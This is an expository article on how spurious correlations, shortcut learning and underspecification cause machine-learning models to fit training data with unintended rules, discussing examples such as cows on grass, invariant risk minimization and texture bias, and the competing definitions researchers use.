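# How shortcut learning, spurious correlation and proxy goals relate in machine learning

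## Why training data does not settle which rule a model learns

In machine learning, people make computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out instructions. Such a program can do well on its examples for a reason its makers didn't intend, and then fail when circumstances change. Researchers call these failures by several names, including *spurious correlation*, *shortcut learning* and *proxy goal*. Some use the names as synonyms, while others insist on the differences. All of these failures can happen because a set of examples usually fits more than one rule.

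In the usual example, someone trains a program to label photographs as "cow" or "camel". Cows mostly graze in pastures and camels mostly live in deserts, so nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. The trained program does very well on similar photographs, but it labels a cow on a beach as "camel".

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the story in this form as a thought experiment, in which the program finds a "simple cheat" and labels green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The observation behind the story is real but involves only cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how a commercial image-tagging service labeled three photographs of cows. The service identified the cow in an alpine pasture. For one seaside picture, its top tags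 were terms such as "water" and "beach", with no animal among them, and for another it identified the animal only as a "mammal".

### From photographs to a decision rule

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. A *feature* is any property of that input that a model can use, such as the outline of the animal, the texture of its hide or the colour of the background. A *label* is the answer that a person has attached to the photograph, here "cow" or "camel". The *model* is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For any setting of these parameters, the model gives an answer for every possible photograph, and this mapping from inputs to outputs is its *decision rule*. The rule therefore covers far more than the training examples, including photographs that nobody has taken yet.

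Training usually starts from parameters with random values. The training program runs a small batch of labelled photographs through the model and computes the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answers get further from the labels. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The model can learn to use any feature that helps match its output to the labels, because nothing in the procedure refers to cows.

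Two different rules could fit photographs of cows in pastures and camels among dunes. One answers "cow" when the picture contains a cow-shaped outline, and the other answers "cow" when the background is green. If the rules agree on every training photograph, they have the same training error, so minimising that error cannot separate them. In a real collection they would disagree on a few photographs, such as those of cows on bare earth. But background colour is a very easy signal, and relying on it barely increases the loss, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes in its version of this example. More generally, Bell and Wang (2024) argue in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the training process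 finds.

The designers, of course, meant the animal. Its shape is an *intended feature*, one on which they want the output to depend. The trouble is that the photographs and labels do not record this intention. Someone who wanted a detector of grassland could have assembled the very same collection and merely given the labels other names. Nor can the designers fix the problem by writing the intended rule down, because nobody knows how to state in full what makes an array of pixels a cow. (If they could, they would hardly need machine learning.)

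### What the usual test misses

Developers test their models on pictures that were not used in training. They commonly shuffle all the available data and set some of it aside, so the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Statisticians call such samples independent and identically distributed, or *i.i.d.* An i.i.d. test is good at catching a model that has only memorised its examples, but poor at catching one that has learned the green-background rule, because the cows in the test pictures also stand on grass.

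A little arithmetic shows how poor. Let *f* and *g* be two decision rules, and let err(*f*) be the probability that *f* gives a wrong answer on a random picture from the training distribution. Only pictures on which the two rules give different answers can contribute to a difference between their error rates, so

|err(*f*) − err(*g*)| ≤ P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)).

If two rules disagree on one input in a thousand, their true error rates differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A larger i.i.d. test set gives more precise estimates of both rates but does not change the gap between them. Yet if the model is then used at the seaside, the rules may disagree on every cow there.

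Shuffling the data makes this worse, according to Arjovsky and colleagues, because it discards evidence that could have distinguished the rules. They note that shuffling is "not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This removed the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

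The alternative is an *out-of-distribution* test, on data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that i.i.d. tests alone cannot distinguish rules that rest on different features, but a single well-chosen change to the data can expose one of them. Beach photographs separate a cow's shape from its usual background, but not from the colour of its hide. A tester can rule out only the rules that depend on features the new pictures vary, and in practice these are mostly features somebody has thought of.

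When several rules fit the training data, which one a model learns depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning everything about the model and its training that makes some fitting rules more likely than others. The architecture, or the way the model's computations connect, is a large part of this bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. Either shape or position was enough to identify the objects in the dataset, and the network learned to use position. A convolutional network could not have learned that rule because it is designed to apply the same small filters all over the image. Different models can therefore learn different rules from the same data, although a preference for features that are simple to compute seems to be common among them.

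The same applies to systems that act. In *reinforcement learning*, an *agent*, such as a program that steers a character through a video game, receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the *reward*, which the designers set up to measure how well the agent is doing. The agent's *policy* is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does next. Nobody labels the correct action. Training instead adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the expected sum of rewards, which is how the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both supervised and reinforcement learning as selecting a function from inputs to outputs, where the outputs are labels in supervised learning and actions in reinforcement learning. A policy is therefore a decision rule too. Two policies can collect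 the same reward in every situation that occurs in training and still act differently in one that does not. Which policy emerges depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

### Fifty networks with the same score

Researchers can measure the part chance plays in which rule a model learns. The best-known attempt is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, in which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a *pipeline* as the full procedure that developers follow to train and validate a model. A pipeline is *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but D'Amour and colleagues argue that they can behave very differently once in use.

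To show this, the researchers ran the same pipeline many times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. They then put the resulting models through *stress tests*, which check requirements beyond the ordinary score. In one case they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The networks averaged 75.9% correct on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the test pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

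The second figure in each pair, the spread between networks, matters most here. The fall from 75.9% to 19.7% affected all the networks and may simply mean that pixelated pictures are hard. That difficulty alone does not explain the spread, because the networks had the same architecture and the same data and performed about equally well on the ordinary test. A single extra test could not have identified a generally robust network, because there wasn't one in the group. In their plain-language account of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) follow one arbitrary network through several kinds of corruption and note that its ranking on one may be a poor guide to its ranking on the next. Larger models first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern.

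Pixelation shows that the networks differ, but not which features each one relies on, which is what matters in the cow-and-camel problem. In other cases from the same study, the seed does seem to have influenced which features the models relied on. Language models trained from different seeds varied in how heavily they relied on associations between gender and occupation. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records varied in how much they relied on the patient's physiology and how much on signals from the hospital's operations.

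McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) got an even starker result in an earlier experiment on language, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All hundred versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the versions on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

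The problem also occurs in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model built on a large language model, using six different random seeds. On held-out recordings from the training collection, the six word error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On a different collection, Common Voice, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the seed that had scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst. All six runs started from identical parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When the researchers increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours with more recordings of the same clean kind, the seeds varied more in how unequally the model treated different groups of speakers.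 This variation shrank but did not disappear when they more than doubled the data and made them more varied. They could not separate the effect of variety from that of volume, but variety probably matters, because more examples of the same kind do little to distinguish between rules that agree on that kind.

Underspecification matters in practice even for people who never test out of distribution. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes the problem in medical imaging. If two runs of the same model can differ by a statistically significant margin, a significant difference between two different models is weaker evidence than it looks, and a claim that one outperforms the other requires a wider gap.

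Some failures of the cow-on-a-beach type come from a structural mismatch between training and use, which D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. If the cow is half hidden behind a fence in many of the training photographs, for example, attending to the grass improves the score. The best rule for those photographs then uses the grass, and every well-trained model can be expected to use it. In underspecification, a good rule would have scored just as well, but nothing in the pipeline favoured it. Retraining with new seeds can reveal underspecification but cannot rule it out. If the behaviour varies from seed to seed, the pipeline did not determine it. If every run makes the same mistake, the data may favour that mistake, or the inductive bias may push every run towards it even though the data allowed a better rule, as seems to have happened with the stars and moons.

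### Three vocabularies

Three research areas use different terms for this problem. Researchers in statistics and robust learning call it *spurious correlation*, though they disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Those who study deep neural networks use *shortcuts* and *shortcut learning*. In AI alignment, which studies AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term *proxy alignment*, and Shah and colleagues use *goal misgeneralization*. Usage is inconsistent even within a field. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that some machine-learning papers use "confounder", which has an established meaning in causal inference, to mean a shortcut.

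If shortcut learning, spurious correlation and proxy goals are the same thing, then a method that stops a classifier from relying on grass is also a method for keeping an agent on its intended goal, and evidence about one problem is also evidence about the other. If they are not, we need to establish where the resemblance ends.

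## What makes a correlation spurious

The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897, long before machine learning, to describe correlation that arises from dividing measurements by one another. In an example from G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, someone measures three bones in many people, shuffles the measurements into random groups of three, and divides the first two numbers in each group by the third. The two ratios will correlate, probably at close to 0.5, even though the numbers in each group are unrelated.

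The shared denominator produces this figure. Suppose the three measurements vary independently around their averages by small proportions *a*, *b* and *c*, each with variance *v*. The first ratio then varies by roughly *a* − *c* and the second by roughly *b* − *c*. Their covariance is *v*, because they have only *c* in common, and each has a variance of 2*v*. The correlation is therefore *v*/2*v*, or 0.5.

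Pearson also applied the word to mixtures of different groups, in a passage that Judea Pearl quotes on a lecture slide, *Pearson's Shock*. Two quantities may be unrelated within each group and still correlate in the pooled data, and this correlation "may properly be called spurious". The correlation in the cow-and-camel photographs could have arisen this way, if somebody pooled pictures from a dairy farm with pictures from a desert. Yule later showed in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) that two unconnected series can correlate strongly when both drift over time. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits the two men with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the next century.

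In statistics today, a correlation is spurious if it arises without a direct causal explanation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) traces this definition to Herbert Simon's work of 1954. Such correlations usually come from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang illustrate chance with the phase of the moon and air pollution, which correlate in one small sample but not in a new one. To check for a common cause, a researcher can hold the suspected cause fixed and see whether the correlation disappears. A more direct check is to change one of the two variables and see whether the other changes.

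Some machine-learning research keeps this causal meaning. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) defines an image feature as non-spurious if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the label, as adding a dog's face would but adding grass would not. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) uses the causal definition for AI agents that store records of their past actions, because two things can occur together in those records without either causing the other.

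### What machine-learning researchers mean by it

Most machine learning researchers use "spurious" to mean something else. To study how they use the word, Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. They screened a random 200, kept 49 after excluding irrelevant and poor ones, and added 16 from bibliographies. From these 65 papers they identified four kinds of reason that researchers give for objecting to a correlation. They and a research assistant then screened the remaining 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287.

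The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was *generalizability*, cited in 126 papers (44%). On this view, a model should use only correlations that carry over to unseen data. Another 104 papers (36%) cited *relevance* to the task, 80 (28%) cited *harmfulness*, meaning social or ethical harm, and 53 (18%) cited *human-likeness*, the idea that a model should use the correlations a person would use for the same task. Only 12 papers (4%) cited causation, which the published table labels "Casual", evidently a typo for "Causal". The percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper could give several reasons.

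These figures count justifications rather than definitions, and many of the papers never define the term. The sorting also depends on judgement. Some researchers who wrote about generalization might well accept the causal definition. But a gap between 44% and 4% is hard to explain by sorting alone.

The gap has a practical explanation. Testing for causation requires changing something in the world and observing the result, but a machine-learning researcher usually has only a fixed set of photographs. In addition, most classifiers are built to predict, and a feature can predict well without causing anything.

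### A thousand cows and camels

A made-up collection contains 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A simple rule labels every animal on grass "cow" and every animal on sand "camel". The table gives the rule's accuracy on this collection and on two others, one with balanced backgrounds and one with the pattern reversed. The last column gives the correlation between grass and "cow", on a scale from −1 to 1.

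| Collection | Cows on grass / sand | Camels on grass / sand | Accuracy of "grass means cow" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 475 / 25 | 25 / 475 | 95% | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% | 0 |
| Reversed | 25 / 475 | 475 / 25 | 5% | −0.9 |

The rule and the animals are the same in all three rows, and only the backgrounds change. Even in the first row, where the rule is 95% accurate, it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, so its accuracy on those two groups is 0%. Overall accuracy hides this, so many researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and background a model handles worst.

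The values in the last column don't depend on any model. The correlation of 0.9 was in the original collection before anyone trained a model on it, and it would still be there if every model trained on those photographs used the animal's outline and ignored the ground. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for such patterns in text, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label in the data from the subset of them that the trained model relies on.

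The same work, however, defines spurious correlation very broadly, as any case where P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*) for a label *y* and an attribute *a*. In the original dataset, the probability of "cow" is 0.5 overall and 0.95 given grass, so grass qualifies. But the probability of "cow" given a cow-shaped outline is 1, so the outline also qualifies unless the attributes have already been limited to suspicious ones.

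Gardner and colleagues (2021) propose that every correlation between a single word and a label in language data is spurious, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. Eisenstein gives the sentence "the pizza was amazing" as a counterexample. Suppose that "amazing" correlates with favourable reviews, and that "pizza" does too because the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" probably doesn't. Word counts alone don't show this difference, so recognising it requires some knowledge of what reviews are.

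### Four ways to draw the line

A definition therefore needs more than the counts to classify the grass as spurious but not the outline. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the statisticians' meaning but leaves causes out of its formal definition. It defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label.

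This definition is hard to apply to the thousand photographs. Grass predicts "cow" with 95% accuracy, and if it predicted nothing there would be no correlation to call spurious. "Non-predictive" presumably means "not predictive in general" or "no part of what makes the animal a cow", but these are different ideas and the definition doesn't specify which is meant. The condition about several labels is also odd, because the original collection meets it only through the 25 camels on grass. If all the cows were on grass and all the camels on sand, the correlation would no longer count as spurious, although a model that used the background would make no errors on that collection. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly objects that a correlation can be both perfect and spurious, and that its strength should not determine whether it is spurious.

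Under that survey's own definition, a correlation is spurious if it is between the target and an input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The correlation with grass therefore counts as spurious whether it holds in 95% or 100% of cases. The definition's weakness is that someone has to decide which features are relevant, and it gives no method for doing so.

The survey also sorts spurious correlations by where they come from. *World-induced* correlations exist in the world, while *sampling-induced* ones appear because a dataset is a distorted sample of it. The survey's running example is based on Waterbirds, a dataset by Sagawa and colleagues (2019) in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds are found on water more often than landbirds are, so the link between bird and background is world-induced. If a photographer's signature appeared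 only on the waterbird pictures, the link between signature and label would be sampling-induced.

Waterbirds falls somewhere in between. It consists of cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, with most birds matched to their usual habitat, so a correlation from the world was copied into the data on purpose. It is one of the standard tests in this area, but perhaps no longer a useful one. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) points out that one training method already reaches 90.5% worst-group accuracy on it, and that balancing the two classes removes much of the difficulty.

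The remedy for a correlation depends on where it comes from. Suppose 80% of the world's cows are standing on grass at any given moment, but 95% of the cows in a dataset are. A more representative sample would lower the dataset's figure to 80%, but not to 50%, because most cows really are on grass.

Arjovsky and colleagues use stability as the criterion instead. For them, a spurious correlation is roughly one that people should not expect to stay the same. Across the rows of the table, the correlation between grass and the label "cow" changes from 0.9 to 0 to −0.9, while a cow's outline goes with the label throughout. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) defines the term more narrowly, calling a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Taken literally, this makes grass spurious when the test collection is the balanced one but not when it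 is the reversed one, where grass still correlates with the label, but negatively. That can't be the intention, since the rule does worst on the reversed collection.

A correlation can only be stable over some range of conditions, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which. If the range includes every possible collection of pictures, every correlation is spurious, because it will fail in some collection. Even a cow's outline would fail to identify cows in a set of photographs of people in cow costumes.

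Lynch and colleagues define spurious features partly by how the model uses them. A feature is spurious if it often occurs with a class but neither causes it nor results from it, and the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses nearly the same wording, but says a proper definition is difficult. Both papers separate harmless spurious features from harmful ones, which can make the classifier predict a class even when no object of that class is in the picture. In one example from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, a classifier labels bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds.

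Under this definition, if two people train networks on the thousand photographs, and one network uses the grass while the other uses the outline, then grass is spurious for the first network but not for the second. Before either network is trained, nothing in the collection is spurious. Whether a model uses a feature is worth knowing, but it is a fact about the model, and we already have the word *shortcut* for that. Lynch and colleagues themselves depart from the definition in the formal description of their benchmark, which defines a spurious correlation as one that is positive in the training data and negative in the test data, without reference to a classifier.

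*Beyond Distribution Shift* treats spuriousness as a property of the data and harm as dependent on the model. A spurious feature is harmful to a model if the task is easier for that model with the correlation intact than with it broken. The same spurious feature can therefore be harmful to one model and benign for another.

### Learning from more than one environment

The stability definition has had the most technical influence because it suggests a training method. Arjovsky and colleagues called their method *invariant risk minimization* (IRM). It needs training data divided into separate batches, called environments, such as photographs from different countries. In their example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand in green pastures, compared with 90% in the other.

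The model has two parts. A representation, Φ, turns each photograph into a set of features, and a classifier, *w*, turns those features into an answer. Let *R*ᵉ be the average loss in environment *e*. IRM looks for the Φ and *w* that

minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment *e*.

IRM requires a single classifier *w* to be the best one in every environment. Suppose Φ records only the background, and cows and camels are equally common. In the first environment, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand; in the second, both figures are 90%. The best classifier then gives a picture with a green background an 80% chance of being a cow in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second. No single *w* is best in both, so IRM rejects this Φ. If Φ records the animal's outline instead, the same classifier can be best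 in both. The most likely label for a green picture is "cow" in both environments, so IRM depends on the difference in the right degree of confidence.

Solving this exactly is very hard because each environment's condition contains its own optimisation problem. The practical version replaces the conditions with a penalty. For each environment, it measures how steeply the loss would fall if the classifier were adjusted to that environment alone, and adds the square of that slope to the ordinary loss.

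Invariant risk minimization (IRM) cannot catch a correlation that is equally strong in all the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) made a more damaging criticism in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They analysed a simple model of the data in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and others, the environmental features, relate to it differently in each. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution uses environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even achieve a lower training loss than the right one. Roughly speaking, with two environments and many details of scenery, some mixture of grass, sky and fencing will relate to "cow" in the same way in both.

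Photographs contain many details of scenery, and datasets rarely cover more than a few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that, in the non-linear case, a predictor can nearly satisfy the practical version of IRM and look almost perfect in training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model when conditions differ enough from those in training. If the environmental correlations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more photographs from the same two countries would not help.

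Lynch and colleagues' results fit this. Their benchmark has 152,064 artificial pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. In half of its tests, each breed appears on its usual background 97% of the time in one training environment and 87% in the other, which is the kind of variation IRM is supposed to exploit. Over all the tests, a standard image-recognition network averaged 63.09% with ordinary training and 60.57% with IRM. The other four special methods compared all did better than ordinary training, one of them only barely.

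None of this refutes the definition, because a correlation can be unstable whether or not anyone has a good method for finding it. But this stability-based definition differs from the statisticians' one, as the IRM paper's first worked example shows. There, *X*₁ causes *Y*, and *Y* causes *X*₂. The best coefficient for predicting *Y* from *X*₁ is 1 in every environment. The best coefficient for predicting *Y* from *X*₂ alone depends on how noisy the environment is, and is about 0.95 in one training environment and 0.98 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore class the correlation with *X*₂ as spurious, even though *Y* directly causes *X*₂.

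Rosenfeld and colleagues object to this in a footnote. They write that a correlation is not spurious when the label causes the feature, and they avoid the word "spurious" because other researchers use it so inconsistently. The same objection applies to the cow example, since one could argue that the kind of animal causes the background, as cows stand on grass because they eat it.

### Moonlight, habitat and "not"

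Some correlations have no direct cause behind them and are still dependable. Bell and Wang's example is the link between the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon affects both. Somebody who dammed a bay and stopped its tide would not make the night any darker, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. All the same, a model that predicted the size of the tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well, and go on doing so for as long as there is a moon. The definitions come apart here:

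| Definition | What somebody must supply | Moonlight as a predictor of tides |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Simon) | The causal structure | Spurious |
| Ye and colleagues | A sense of "non-predictive" | Not spurious, on the ordinary sense of the word |
| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | A list of relevant features | Not spurious if the task is only to predict |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | The environments that count | Not spurious where nights are dark and clear |
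| Lynch and colleagues | A trained model | Spurious if the model uses it, but perhaps harmless |

Habitat is a harder case because it can be evidence that a bird is a waterbird even though it is not part of what makes it one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the background as irrelevant because a landbird in front of water does not become a waterbird, but this shows only that habitat doesn't define a waterbird. If 90% of the birds over water are waterbirds and a birdwatcher can see only a blurred shape on a lake, "waterbird" is the best guess, though it will be wrong for every landbird over water. Whether that is acceptable depends on who needs the answer and what they will do with it.

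The survey also covers the case where the designers decide they want the model to classify birds by habitat instead. The background then becomes the relevant feature, and the correlation between the bird's body and the target becomes spurious, even if the photographs stay the same.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts punctuation in a review with words such as "not". Punctuation is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable, so a model should give the same answer without it. "Not" may correlate with unfavourable reviews, but a model that relied on this correlation alone would misread "not bad at all". A model that ignored the word would also make mistakes, because the word affects the review's meaning. The paper describes such a feature as necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. Researchers call both kinds of feature "spurious",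 but a method that removes every trace of a spurious feature suits only irrelevant ones such as punctuation.

### Does "spurious" only mean "unwanted"?

If a change of purpose can turn a spurious correlation into a useful one, "spurious" may seem to express only disapproval. Joshi and colleagues observe that language researchers use the word informally for any undesirable correlation between a feature and a label. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness seems to be "in the eye of the beholder". Their sharper criticism is that the word sounds technical, which hides the fact that somebody has made a choice.

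Counting how often cows appear on grass can't show whether a classifier should use the grass to identify cows. Eisenstein similarly argues on mathematical grounds that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. For example, the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on which actors are in the film, even if their names correlate with it, but a person has to supply that knowledge because the data don't contain it.

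Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the model's purpose, but it is not a matter of taste. Suppose the developers specify the task, including the right answer for awkward pictures, and the range of settings in which people will use the model. If the task is to name the animal and all the pictures will come from the farms and deserts that supplied the original collection, "grass means cow" will still score 95%, and the correlation is sound enough for anyone who can accept a 5% error rate. It is no longer sound enough if the range includes beaches. Two developers may disagree about whether to include beaches, but once they decide, they can test whether the correlation is reliable enough for the task.

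*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a language model's broad training text, rather than human judgment, to define which correlations are spurious. Developers first train the model on this text, then train it further on a narrow task. The narrow examples may all share an incidental trait, such as the voice of a particular persona. The correlation between task and trait counts as spurious if the two are independent in the broad text. The model would not have predicted such a correlation from the broad text, which makes it possible to detect. This definition is precise, but it excludes any correlation already present in the broad text, however objectionable.

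Few developers can list all the settings in which people will use their model. A phrase like "natural shifts" does little to narrow them down, since it might mean photographs from another city or from another continent. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that groups with different interests, including users and developers, should define the tests, but these groups would still have to choose which settings to cover.

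Stating the task and range also does little to settle whether a correlation is spurious in some of the papers that appeal to harm. Most of the world's nurses are women, and an image generator that responds to "nurse" with pictures of women reproduces a real and fairly stable correlation. A test of accuracy would find no error. People who object to those pictures object to how the generator represents the world, and its developers would have to decide whether it should show occupations as they are now or as they could be.

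## What counts as a shortcut, and why models take them

Grass correlated with the label "cow" in the photographs before anyone trained a model on them, but a shortcut exists only once a model has learned a decision rule. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by which tests the rule passes and which it fails. They sort decision rules into four classes, each a subset of the one before.

Of all the rules a model could learn, some give the right answers on the training examples, and some of those also pass the i.i.d. test. The intended rule does both and also works out of distribution. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails an out-of-distribution test that the intended rule would pass.

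In the training drawings of stars and moons, every star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they had fewer white pixels. The table shows how five possible rules would do on different sets of drawings.

| Rule | Training drawings | Fresh drawings of the same kind | Positions mixed | Sizes mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
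| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Look the drawing up in a memorised list | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Count the white pixels | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The network had learned to rely on position, so it did very well on new drawings of the same kind but no better than chance once position no longer indicated the answer. A tester who varied only the sizes would have noticed nothing wrong.

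The memorised list is an extreme case of *overfitting*, which people sometimes confuse with shortcut learning because both produce good results in training and bad ones later. The i.i.d. test catches overfitting but not shortcuts. Training on more examples of the same kind usually helps an overfitted model, but it doesn't push a model away from a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those examples too.

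The definition refers to the intended rule because some tests are unfair. White noise is out of distribution for a network trained on photographs, but it has no correct label, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. They also accept that people decide which rule is intended, much as Bell and Wang say of spuriousness.

A model that has learned a shortcut does generalise, but not in the way its designers wanted. For example, Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. The networks had presumably learned to detect something like curves or strings, and they applied that rule to a picture with no guitar in it.

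### Rats and a horse

Students of animal behaviour have a similar problem, which they call unintended cue learning. In a story that Geirhos and colleagues tell, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, although rats have crude colour vision at best. They were actually smelling the paint on the walls. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the remarkable ability disappeared. (The source is a conversation with Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s.)

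Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to understand questions in human language. He was actually responding to the questioners' facial expressions, and could not answer without seeing a face. Some machine-learning researchers call shortcuts "Clever Hans behaviour", and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the two terms as equivalent.

In both cases the experimenters found the shortcut by removing a cue, as an out-of-distribution test does. Geirhos and colleagues draw a rule from these stories, adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan: nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results just as well.

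### How the two terms relate

Researchers relate "shortcut" to "spurious correlation" in at least three ways. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the terms "largely synonymous in the literature". They add that "spurious" more often describes features that got into a badly built dataset by accident, while "shortcut" more often describes features that a model easily comes to rely on.

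*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats spurious correlations as a cause of shortcuts, which appear when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, instead call spurious correlation a special case of shortcut learning. In their version of the cow example, the network creates the spurious correlation when it learns to detect cows only when grass is present, so the term refers to something the network does rather than to a pattern in the photographs.

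*Texture bias* is a good test of these accounts because texture is a real attribute of the object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures with style transfer, a technique that gives one image the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

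A network can classify many ImageNet pictures from texture alone. One network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of the test pictures. Researchers also repainted the whole of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on the data.

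Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They suppressed shape, texture and colour cues instead of setting them against one another, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on *local* shape and that modern architectures and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. They also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. The disagreement may be partly about words, because the 2018 definition of texture includes small repeated shapes, such as many bottles side by side. Both groups could be describing networks that use local detail and neglect the overall outline.

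If a network calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant, it has taken a shortcut, because its rule passes the ordinary ImageNet test but fails one that people pass easily. Yet the correlation between elephants and elephant skin is hardly spurious. Being an elephant causes the skin, and the two go together in zoos as well as on savannahs. The network's mistake is to treat one real attribute as the whole definition of the animal. Unless an elephant's skin counts as irrelevant to recognising elephants, some shortcuts don't come from spurious correlations, and the two terms can't be synonyms.

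The drawings of stars and moons are a problem for the "special case" account. A convolutional network can't use position, but position is still spuriously correlated with the label in the data. The drawings therefore contain a spurious correlation without a shortcut, which would be impossible if spurious correlations were a kind of shortcut. Dolatabadi and colleagues can avoid this problem because they use "spurious correlation" for the learned behaviour, but they then need another name for the pattern in the drawings.

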